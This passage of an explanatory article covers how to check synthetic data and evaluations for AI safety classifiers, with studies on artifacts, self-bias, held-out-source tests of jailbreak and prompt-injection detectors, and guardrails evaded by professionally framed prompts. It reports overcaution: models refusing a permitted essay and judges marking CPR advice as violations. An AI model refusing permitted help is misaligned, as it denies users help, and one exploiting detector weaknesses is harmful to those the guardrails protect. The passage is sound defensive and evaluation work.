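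The results show that disagreement is a good way to choose which cases to read, but disagreement doesn't prove that a rule is faulty. As Xie and colleagues point out, models can also disagree because their training or ability differs, and a fault that every model handles in the same way produces no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found a possible example of such a fault when all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

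In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set out to test models rather than the specifications. They took 118 statements from specifications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to generate 20 prompts for each, 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and language models judged whether each answer complied with the statement.

For the main measure, each company's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers against the company's specification, which was taken to be correct. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

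Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations for one set of low scores and found a fault in an OpenAI statement about preventing imminent harm. The statement tells the assistant to acknowledge its lack of expertise and give only generic advice, so the judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The researchers blame both the statement's wording and the judges' narrow reading of it.

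The pharmacy's eighth rule is a similar mistake, but a low score is less likely to reveal it because the classifier has learned to follow the rule. The chatbots in SpecEval scored badly because they gave useful help despite the statement.

### Writing a second policy from the same purpose

The check that takes the most work is to have a second team write its own policy from a statement of purpose, without seeing the first policy or its hard cases. The pharmacy's statement might be "Stop people getting prescription medicines without a prescription, and help everyone else." The developers then apply both policies to the same messages and examine every case where the labels differ. Pretschner and Philipps similarly advise building separate models for a program and its tests.

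The messages should come from both policies. If they all came from the first, none would cover subjects that the first team forgot, so a rule that only the second team thought of would not apply to any of them.

Suppose the pharmacy's second team writes seven rules, including the three bans from the first policy that were sound. It has no rule against travellers' questions, and one of its rules allows help with reaching a doctor "at home or abroad". A generator writes 100 messages for each rule in each policy, or 1,500 in all. The policies give different labels to 130 messages, all from travellers.

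The difference shows only that at least one policy departs from the purpose. The owners have to decide which one, and in this case it is the first policy. This check finds the wrongful ban even in messages that all six labellers had agreed to block.

A second policy does not reveal the missing rule in this case, because the second team also forgot about orders on a relative's prescription. If that team had thought of such orders, its generator would have written 100 messages about them, and the first policy would have allowed all 100. A second policy can therefore expose both wrong and missing rules, but only where the two teams made different mistakes.

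Developers can start by comparing the texts. IBM's tools include a program that looks for content that one policy allows and the other forbids, and for risks that appear in only one of them. Baracaldo and colleagues advise having experts verify its output. For the pharmacy, such a program should flag the travellers' rule before anyone generates a message.

The teams should also differ in what they know, because a pharmacist and a fraud investigator are likely to overlook different things. If both teams ask the same language model for a first draft, they may start with the same omissions.

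### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Labellers can agree on a wrong label because they all apply a bad rule correctly, as they do with the travellers' questions, or because they all make the same mistake in applying a good one. Language models are prone to shared mistakes, partly because developers train them on similar data.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both are wrong is:

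p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept about 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations as averages, one across pairs of models from the same family and one across pairs from different families. They tested 15 models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using models from several companies is still sensible, but it does not make their agreement strong evidence.

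Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by a standard formula the nine votes carried as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

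The same thing happens with questions about written rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

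These studies measured answers to questions with known solutions, so their percentages don't transfer directly to a pharmacy's policy. They do show why developers should not spend all their review time on disagreements. Chakrabarti and colleagues saved a lot of work by setting aside every item that the two versions of their policy agreed on, but the pharmacy's developers should also have someone who knows the purpose of the rules read a random sample of the agreed cases. That person could notice that six labellers had all turned away a traveller who needed blood-pressure tablets.

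## Checking generated data for patterns left by its instructions and its author

A policy with no errors can still produce misleading data. People and language models repeat certain words and sentence forms when they write many examples, and some of these appear more often with one label than another. Surface patterns that come from how the data was made are called artifacts, and a classifier can use them instead of the text's meaning. A random held-out split puts the same artifacts in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on them still scores well.

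### Patterns that people copied from their instructions

Much of the early work on artifacts concerned natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Researchers paid online crowdworkers to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple text classifier could do well on such data without seeing the premise. For example, when the premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false hypothesis contained the word "not", and the neutral one added a purpose, to provide for her family.

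Some artifacts come from the habits of individual writers. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) recorded the time and keystrokes that 73 crowdworkers spent writing 1,225 reading comprehension questions. Models that saw only part of the input did better on questions by the workers who took the most shortcuts, and models trained on those workers' questions generalised less well.

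Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks whose instructions to workers included a handful of example questions. They searched each set of examples by hand for repeated patterns of two or more words, merged similar ones, and called the most frequent the dominant pattern. On average, 72.7% of a benchmark's instruction examples followed its dominant pattern, as did 60.5% of the items that workers then wrote. The share was similar in the training sets (59%) and the test sets (62%).

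In Quoref, a benchmark about working out whom a text refers to, "What is the name" began about 36% of the instruction examples and about 59% of the collected questions. In four other benchmarks, an instruction pattern was also more common in the collected data than in the instructions. All five benchmarks had relatively many instruction examples, so adding examples does not necessarily solve the problem.

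Parmar and colleagues thought it unlikely that the patterns were just the natural way to ask certain kinds of questions. People can ask about duration in several ways, but 87.6% of the duration questions in one benchmark used "how long", as did every example in its instructions. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the benchmarks without showing any examples, the dominant patterns were much less frequent.

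They then ran two experiments on seven of the benchmarks, training models only on items that followed the dominant pattern in one and on all items in the other. In both, they scored the models separately on test items with and without the pattern, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the models were T5 language models, either base (220 million parameters) or large (770 million).

| Training items | Model | F1 with pattern | F1 without pattern | Relative drop |
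|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | Base | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Pattern only | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| All | Base | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| All | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

The larger models relied less on the patterns, but the averages exaggerate the difference in the first experiment. The base averages include DROP, a benchmark about quantities in a text, while the large averages don't, because DROP needed a specialised model that had no large version. Without DROP, the base models' declines would be about 16% and 10%.

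DROP also gives the clearest evidence that narrow training data can cause the gap. A model trained only on questions with the pattern scored 75.7 on such questions and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 on those with the pattern and 78.9 on those without it. It did slightly better on the questions without the pattern once it had trained on similar ones, so they were not harder.

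Other exceptions included a science benchmark, where the pattern made almost no difference. With full training, the large models did better without the pattern on three of the six benchmarks, although one of those differences was only 0.1 points. An instruction pattern often inflates a score, but developers have to measure by how much in their own data.

### The same habits in language models

A generator also works from instructions, often with a few examples. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that crowdworkers had received for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Each model wrote hypotheses for the same premises, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers trained classifiers that saw only the hypotheses. Guessing among the three labels gives about 33% accuracy,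 but the classifiers reached 72% on the human data and between 86% and 96% on the generated data.

Many of the labels could be predicted from single words. "Swimming" occurred in over 16,000 of GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of those contradicted their premises. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times, because it was an easy way to contradict a premise about another activity. In Llama's data, "Someone" appeared about 4,000 times, always in neutral hypotheses, and the prompt's own example of a neutral hypothesis used the same word. Classifying hypotheses by just ten words was correct for over 60% of the generated data but barely better than guessing on the human data.

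Frequent patterns do not always harm the classifier. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied the known shortcut of calling a hypothesis true when all its words appear in the premise. They trained versions of Llama 2 on human inference data, then on up to 73,080 generated examples. Among true hypotheses, 3.9% of the generated ones had this overlap, compared with 1.6% of the human ones.

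Zhang and Pavlick expected the extra training to raise scores on an ordinary test and lower them on a test designed to catch the shortcut. This happened clearly for only one of their six starting models. The overlap had become more common under the other labels too, so it predicted the answer only slightly better than before. When they selected generated examples so that those with overlap were always labelled "true" and those without it never were, accuracy fell towards zero on the cases that the shortcut gets wrong. Developers therefore need to know how strongly a pattern predicts a label and whether their classifier uses it.

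### Generated tests are often easier

Even careful prompting may not make a generated test as demanding as one written by people. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA (which is about negation). They revised their prompts repeatedly. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions for each passage, and they used further calls to a language model to select the first that passed a series of checks.

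Sixteen language researchers then compared human and generated items without knowing which was which. They judged the generated items valid more often than the human ones in four of the six types. For paraphrases in CondaQA, for example, they accepted 77.4% of the generated items and 64.5% of the human ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items followed the guidelines more closely because they were simpler.

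The researchers next gave both versions to five models. CondaQA groups each question with four versions of a passage, and the "all four" columns below show the share of groups in which a model answered the question correctly for every version. The DROP figures are F1 scores.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human | Generated | CondaQA all four, human | Generated | DROP, human | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
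| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals. This may be partly because the people who built the original dataset accepted a question only if an older model could not answer it, a condition Gill and colleagues did not impose. The increases were smaller in CondaQA, and Llama did much worse on the generated groups than on the human ones.

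The generated version of CondaQA also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the human-written questions and the highest on the generated ones. Llama fell from first to last on complete groups. The samples were small (the percentages imply about 44 groups in each version), so differences of a few points mean little. The ranking on DROP did not change.

Research on search engines has found more stable rankings. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 search systems on 51 real queries and 31 generated ones. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With human judgments of the results, tau was 0.82, so about 91% of pairs of systems came out in the same order. When GPT-4 also judged the results for the generated queries,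 tau was 0.86. But systems of every type scored higher on the generated queries than on the real ones.

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, analysed the same collection again with a statistical model that accounted for the system, the query and the judge. They found that scores on a common measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, were 0.207 higher when GPT-4 judged the results than when people did. They concluded that synthetic tests distort absolute scores more than comparisons between systems.

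The two retrieval studies reached different results on favouritism. The 2024 study found little or no advantage for systems built on the model that wrote the queries. The 2025 study reported a bias towards GPT-based systems when GPT-4 was the judge, but the extra advantage was small (0.032) on one measure and not statistically significant on the other. Both studies used a single collection, so neither settles the question.

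The retrieval results also differ from the CondaQA results, possibly because the search systems ranged from traditional keyword methods to language models, and large differences in quality are easier to preserve than the smaller ones among five capable models. The difference may also arise because human experts kept only 31 of the 97 generated queries they reviewed. A generated test is therefore safer for comparing versions of a classifier, especially very different ones, than for predicting recall in real use.

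### Generators related to the judge or to the model under test

Many pipelines use language models both to write data and to judge it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the generator and the judge are related in *Preference Leakage*. They counted the two as related if they were the same model, if one was trained on the other's outputs or made by training the other further, or if both belonged to the same family, such as GPT.

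For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The original models then judged which student in each pair gave the better reply to questions from two public benchmarks.

Let W be a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and V its win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. Their average is A = (W + V)/2, and the student's relative advantage under its own teacher is (W − A)/A. The preference leakage score is the mean of this advantage across the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, A is 50% and the score is 20%.

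With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen 2.5. Because a win for one student is a loss for the other, the score measures how far two judges disagree in the expected direction but does not show which is biased. Every large score involved Gemini, so Gemini may account for more of the effect than the average suggests.

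The effect became weaker as the relation became more distant:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Mixing in other data reduced the bias score roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Style and format explained part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

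A safety classifier returns a verdict rather than an essay, so a judge cannot favour its writing style directly, and these percentages do not apply to it. The finding matters more for the judge that checks the generated examples. If that judge is the generator or a closely related model, it may accept examples because they resemble its own output, so its approval is weak evidence that the labels are right.

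A model can also have an advantage on a test it wrote itself. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this self-bias for seven models. It divided each model's score on its own benchmark by the average score of a group of reference models, to adjust for difficulty, and then subtracted the same ratio on a human benchmark. For example, if a model scores 77% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, and 66% on the human one, where they also average 66%, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00, or 0.10. The seven models averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

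Yuan and colleagues estimated three causes separately. They measured the effect of style by having the model paraphrase human questions. They measured the effect of its choice of subjects by using its own questions, reworded, with labels from OpenAI's o3-mini, which stood in for human annotators. They measured the effect of wrong labels by keeping the human questions and having the model supply the answers. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the combined effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so the mistake is marked correct.

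A policy-generated test could have a similar problem. The instruction fixes each label in advance, but the generator sometimes writes a message that does not fit it. If the generator makes the same kind of error in the training data, the classifier can learn the wrong label and be scored as correct for repeating it on the test.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger effect in machine translation. A model gained an advantage from either writing the test or grading the answers, and a larger one from doing both. Each model ranked itself first, regardless of the others' results. Telling the models to write diverse test items did not remove the bias, because each kept its own style, but using more varied source texts reduced it.

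Gill and colleagues' results do not fit this pattern. GPT-4 Turbo wrote their questions, yet it dropped from second to fourth in accuracy on CondaQA and stayed third on DROP. People supplied the answers to those questions, and the researchers discarded the questions on which people disagreed. This would have removed many wrong labels, which Yuan and colleagues found to be the main cause of self-bias.

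### What a filter removes

Most pipelines filter their output, which can make the test easier. In IBM's pipeline, for example, the model that checks prompts against the policy also discards harmful messages that it fails to recognise as harmful, and these may be the most important ones to include.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 messages that all break a rule, and the filtering model recognises 900 of them and discards the other 100. The classifier flags 855 of the 900 (95%) but only 50 of the 100, partly because the same filter removed similar messages from the classifier's training data. The classifier's recall on all 1,000 messages is 90.5%, but the developers measure 95% because their test set contains only the messages the filter kept.

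The loss can be more serious when the policy has a gap. A generator told to write about forging a prescription might instead write about ordering medicine on a sister's prescription. The pharmacy's policy has no rule against that, so a model that applies the policy would discard the message as a failed attempt, even though it would have shown the developers that a rule was missing.

Filters that keep only the examples judges agree on have the same weakness, because the examples they remove are often near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Gill and colleagues similarly ask whether their own checks, which made more of the generated questions valid, also made the questions easier.

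Developers can limit the damage from filtering by keeping the messages the filter discards. Someone who knows the purpose of the rules should read a random sample of them and sort them into real failures, valid but difficult cases, and cases the policy doesn't cover. The valid cases can go back into the test. If adding them lowers the classifier's score, the developers should report the lower score.

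### Four checks on a generated dataset

The easiest check is to search the data for repeated phrases. The developers list the distinctive phrases in the policy and in the generator's prompts, including any sample messages, and count how often each occurs under each label. They should also look for repeated phrases that don't come from the policy or the prompts. To do this, Proebsting and Poliak calculated, for each word, the share of examples containing it that had a given label. They kept words with a share of at least 80% and sorted them by frequency, since a rare word has little effect on the score.

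Some of these words will be legitimate clues, such as "forge" in requests to forge prescriptions. A phrase is suspicious if real users would use it less often or if harmless messages could easily contain it. For example, the pharmacy's generator might copy "without a prescription" from the policy into most of its harmful messages. Real buyers may write "no rx" instead, and a harmless customer may ask which allergy tablets are available without a prescription.

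Next, the developers train a second, deliberately crude classifier on surface features alone, such as a message's length, punctuation, first word and language. If it predicts the labels better than chance, the real classifier could be using the same clues. To estimate chance accuracy, the developers repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the crude classifier and record its accuracy. If its accuracy with the true labels is higher than in nearly all the shuffled runs, the features carry information about the label. When each example has two parts, such as a question and an answer, the developers can also hide the part that should determine the label, as the early researchers hid the premise.

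These two checks show that a shortcut is available. To see whether the real classifier uses it, the developers can score it separately on test items with and without the pattern, as Parmar and colleagues did. The items compared should have the same label and fall under the same rule, because otherwise a difference in subject could look like an effect of the wording.

Suppose a phrase appears in 600 of a test's 1,000 harmful messages, and the classifier flags 98% of those and 80% of the other 400. Its recall on the test is 90.8%. If only 5% of real harmful messages contained the phrase and nothing else differed, its recall on them would be about 81%.

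Messages with the phrase might still be easier to classify for some other reason. A stricter test is to rewrite the same messages without the phrase while keeping their meaning, as Li and colleagues did when they removed the style from students' answers. A person needs to check that the labels still fit the rewritten messages. If the classifier flags far fewer of the rewritten messages than of the originals, it was relying on the phrase.

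The last check is to test the classifier on messages generated by a different model. A drop in the score could mean either that the classifier learned the first model's habits or that the new messages are harder. To tell which, the developers can train a second classifier on the new model's data and test both classifiers on both datasets. If the second classifier does well on the new messages and the first does not, difficulty alone does not explain the drop. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, the best classifier on each test was always the one trained on data from the same source.

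An unchanged score is again the weaker evidence, because different models also share some habits of wording. Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers did much better on data from another language model than on data written by people. A classifier trained only on the human data scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses but 72% on the human test, so switching from human to generated text can raise a score. A more demanding test is to leave every example from one source out of training, since detectors of attacks on chatbots can also learn to recognise which dataset an example came from.

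When these checks reveal an artifact, the remedy depends on where it came from. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each writer a different random sample from a varied and growing pool of examples, and developers can do the same with a generator's prompts. HaloGuard pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that shares much of its vocabulary, which makes individual words less useful for predicting the label. Using several generators reduces the influence of any one generator's habits. Yuan and colleagues had models paraphrase each other's questions and compare answers, then combined their benchmarks. On average, this raised the correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Self-bias also fell, mostly because of combining the benchmarks.

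### Splitting the seed material before generation

Developers can also prevent some artifacts from appearing in both the training and test data. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Softplan that routes court communications to the right department and judges their urgency. Few labelled documents were available, so most of its training data is synthetic.

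The pipeline first draws the facts of an imaginary communication at random, such as the legal matter, the deadline and whether a court has issued an injunction. It then computes the labels from these facts using fixed rules. It writes the text last, using themes, sentence templates and phrases from seed material.

Antunes and colleagues divide this stock into separate parts for training, validation, choosing thresholds, and the final test before generating anything. No item or paraphrase appears in more than one part. A random split of the finished documents would have put the same templates in both the training and test data.

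They also train a crude classifier on features such as length, metadata and the presence of a phrase, and require that it do no better than it does with shuffled labels. To test this check, they plant shortcuts in the data and confirm that it detects them. A feature that properly determines one label is allowed to predict that label but no other. For example, whether the institution is a party to the case can legitimately predict whether the communication concerns the institution at all.

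Another of the developers' safeguards may make the test easier. They use a classifier trained on the training templates to identify the type of legal act in every template from the other three parts, and they rewrite any template it misclassifies. This catches ambiguous templates, but it could also remove clear ones whose wording differs from that of the training templates. Developers who copy the method should have a person check that a misclassified template is ambiguous before rewriting it.

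A first trial on real legal documents shows why any overall score should be reported with a simple baseline. The system agreed with the language model that Softplan already used on 91.2% of 9,092 documents, while a simpler classifier based on word counts agreed on 90.2%. The new system's advantage was mostly on rare types of document. On the eleven types with 50 or fewer test documents, its average F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.37 for the simpler classifier. The overall agreement rates reflect little of this difference. Because another model supplied the labels, these figures do not measure accuracy against human judgment.

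Splitting the seed material removes shared wording, but all four parts still get their labels from the same rules. Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot certify the text as realistic, and that rules that don't match the institution's practice "will be applied faithfully and wrongly".

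## Holding out whole sources to measure the loss of accuracy

Even when developers split the seed material, the same pipeline writes both the training and test data. A stricter check is a source-held-out test, in which developers test the classifier on a whole dataset that contributed nothing to its training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does this for every dataset in a collection:

1. Gather labelled datasets from several sources and convert their labels to a common "harmful" and "harmless".
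2. Set one dataset aside and train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Test that classifier on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has served as the test once.
5. Compare the results with those from a random split of the same data.

With 17 datasets, a developer trains 17 classifiers. The developer normally deploys an eighteenth, trained on all 17 datasets, and the procedure estimates how well it would do on a source it has never seen.

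In a random split, every dataset contributes to both the training and test data. Suppose one dataset contains only malicious emails in a distinctive layout, and another contains only ordinary business emails. A classifier can score well on a random split by recognising the layout. If the developers instead keep the malicious dataset out of training and use it only for testing, the classifier can't learn to associate that layout with malicious emails and has to judge them by their content.

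The held-out dataset also has to contain different examples from the training datasets, not just have a different name. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, of which 18 come from the older AdvBench dataset and 27 from the HarmBench dataset and a related competition. A developer who trained on AdvBench and HarmBench and held out JailbreakBench could be testing partly on training data.

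### The gap for detectors of malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the procedure to 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious examples include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI system reads) and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two datasets because they used the same standing instruction, which left 17 to hold out. The classifiers were probes of a language model's internal activity.

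Fomin mainly measures AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

For the random split, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pool at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 on this split. Its AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each source in turn, so the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

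Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models. Cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 for all four, and holding out the source lowered it by between 0.080 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.165 (Qwen 3.5 2B).

Six of the datasets came with their own test portions, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on a familiar source with accuracy on the same source when it was new to the classifier:

| Dataset | Contents | Familiar source | Source held out | Loss in points |
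|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% malicious | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% malicious | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% malicious | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% malicious | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples, and Deepset's test portion has only 116 prompts, so its loss is within sampling error. The larger losses would matter a great deal in practice. For example, all the Enron emails are harmless, so every error on them is a false positive, and the classifier's false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

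The average loss is a poor guide to the loss on any one source. When a dataset of injections aimed at AI agents was held out of training, the classifier recognised 98.9% of its examples with Llama 3.1 8B but none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

Part of the loss occurs because the best threshold differs between datasets. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, and developers cannot find it without labelled examples from the held-out source. But a better threshold would not remove the whole loss. AUC within a single held-out dataset, which does not depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

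The other 11 datasets each contain only one kind of example, so a classifier that recognises the dataset can predict the label from that alone. This does not explain the whole gap, because Fomin also found a gap in the mixed datasets, where recognising the dataset does not determine the label. The average gap there was 41.1 points, or 12.5 points without one dataset that is 95% malicious. The gaps for the remaining five ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points.

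### Whether classifiers recognise the dataset

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. When it used the model's internal activity directly, it was right 89.1% of the time.

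As with the crude classifiers described earlier, this result shows only that the clues are available. Fomin tested whether the detector of malicious prompts used them by looking at how its weights changed when a dataset was left out of training. Let w be a feature's weight after training on everything and w₋ᵢ its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is the smallest value of w₋ᵢ/w across all the datasets. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, retention is 0.2, so most of the feature's apparent value depended on that dataset.

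Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These figures depend on the cutoff. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

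Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Several changed how much weight each dataset or category received in training. Another trained the classifier against a second model that predicted which dataset an example came from, so that the classifier would learn to discard clues to the source. The effects on average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Fomin did not try every possible setting, so a better-tuned version might help more.

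The worst remedy was to erase the 16 directions in the model's internal activity that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, while erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin suggests that the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies harm. This is plausible, because attempts to extract a password make a dataset malicious and are also part of what makes it easy to recognise. Developers therefore cannot rely on removing the information that identifies a source later, and using data from more varied sources may work better.

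Holding out one dataset can still be too lenient a test if a similar one remains in training. When Fomin left out the whole category of plain harmful requests, made up of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on those datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, evidently because the classifier had learned about each from the other. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category changed accuracy by only about one point. Developers whose "sources" are several generators working from one policy are likely to have the same problem as with the harmful requests, since the generators' datasets will probably resemble each other.

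### Published classifiers on new prompts

A company that uses another developer's classifier usually can't retrain it and may not know what data it was trained on. It can still compare the classifier's results on public benchmarks with its results on newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) did this for ten guardrail models, safety classifiers that developers publish for others to use. The test had 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new.

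Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the large losses may come from contamination, the presence of the public prompts in the models' training data. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

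The change in accuracy is hard to interpret because the two sets have different mixes. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones (93%). A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, although its behaviour would be identical. Recall avoids this problem. Young's totals imply the following figures, which are ranges because they leave open how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right:

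| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's decline is real, but LlamaGuard's 26-point loss in accuracy comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. A small loss doesn't show that a classifier is good, because one that guessed at random would have no gap in recall. Granite's loss was small, but it caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and misjudged about a third of the harmless ones.

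Contamination may explain Qwen3Guard's decline, but Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The 57-point drop in accuracy is too large to be explained by the small sample, since the margin of error on the new set is 8.2 points. Another possible reason is that the new prompts are harder. Young wrote them for the study, and notes that this may have favoured styles expected to get past the guardrails. Many of them give a plausible professional reason for the request, while most of the public prompts ask for something openly harmful.

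The definition of harm may also have changed. Young's examples of prompts that a guardrail should block include a plea for a refund after the return period has ended. A general guardrail has no reason to block that unless its policy covers refunds. Another example, from a group of ten borderline prompts, is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, which many policies would allow a model to answer. The guardrails let the borderline prompts through 88% of the time, and each time counted as a miss. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, but the guardrails' developers may have had a different standard in mind.

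New prompts that match the public ones in topic, style and definition of harm would give a clearer test of contamination. If Qwen3Guard did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, memorisation would be a likely cause. If it did well on the new prompts and badly only on the professional framing, it would have a coverage gap, which more varied training data might fix.

### Testing a detector on a different task

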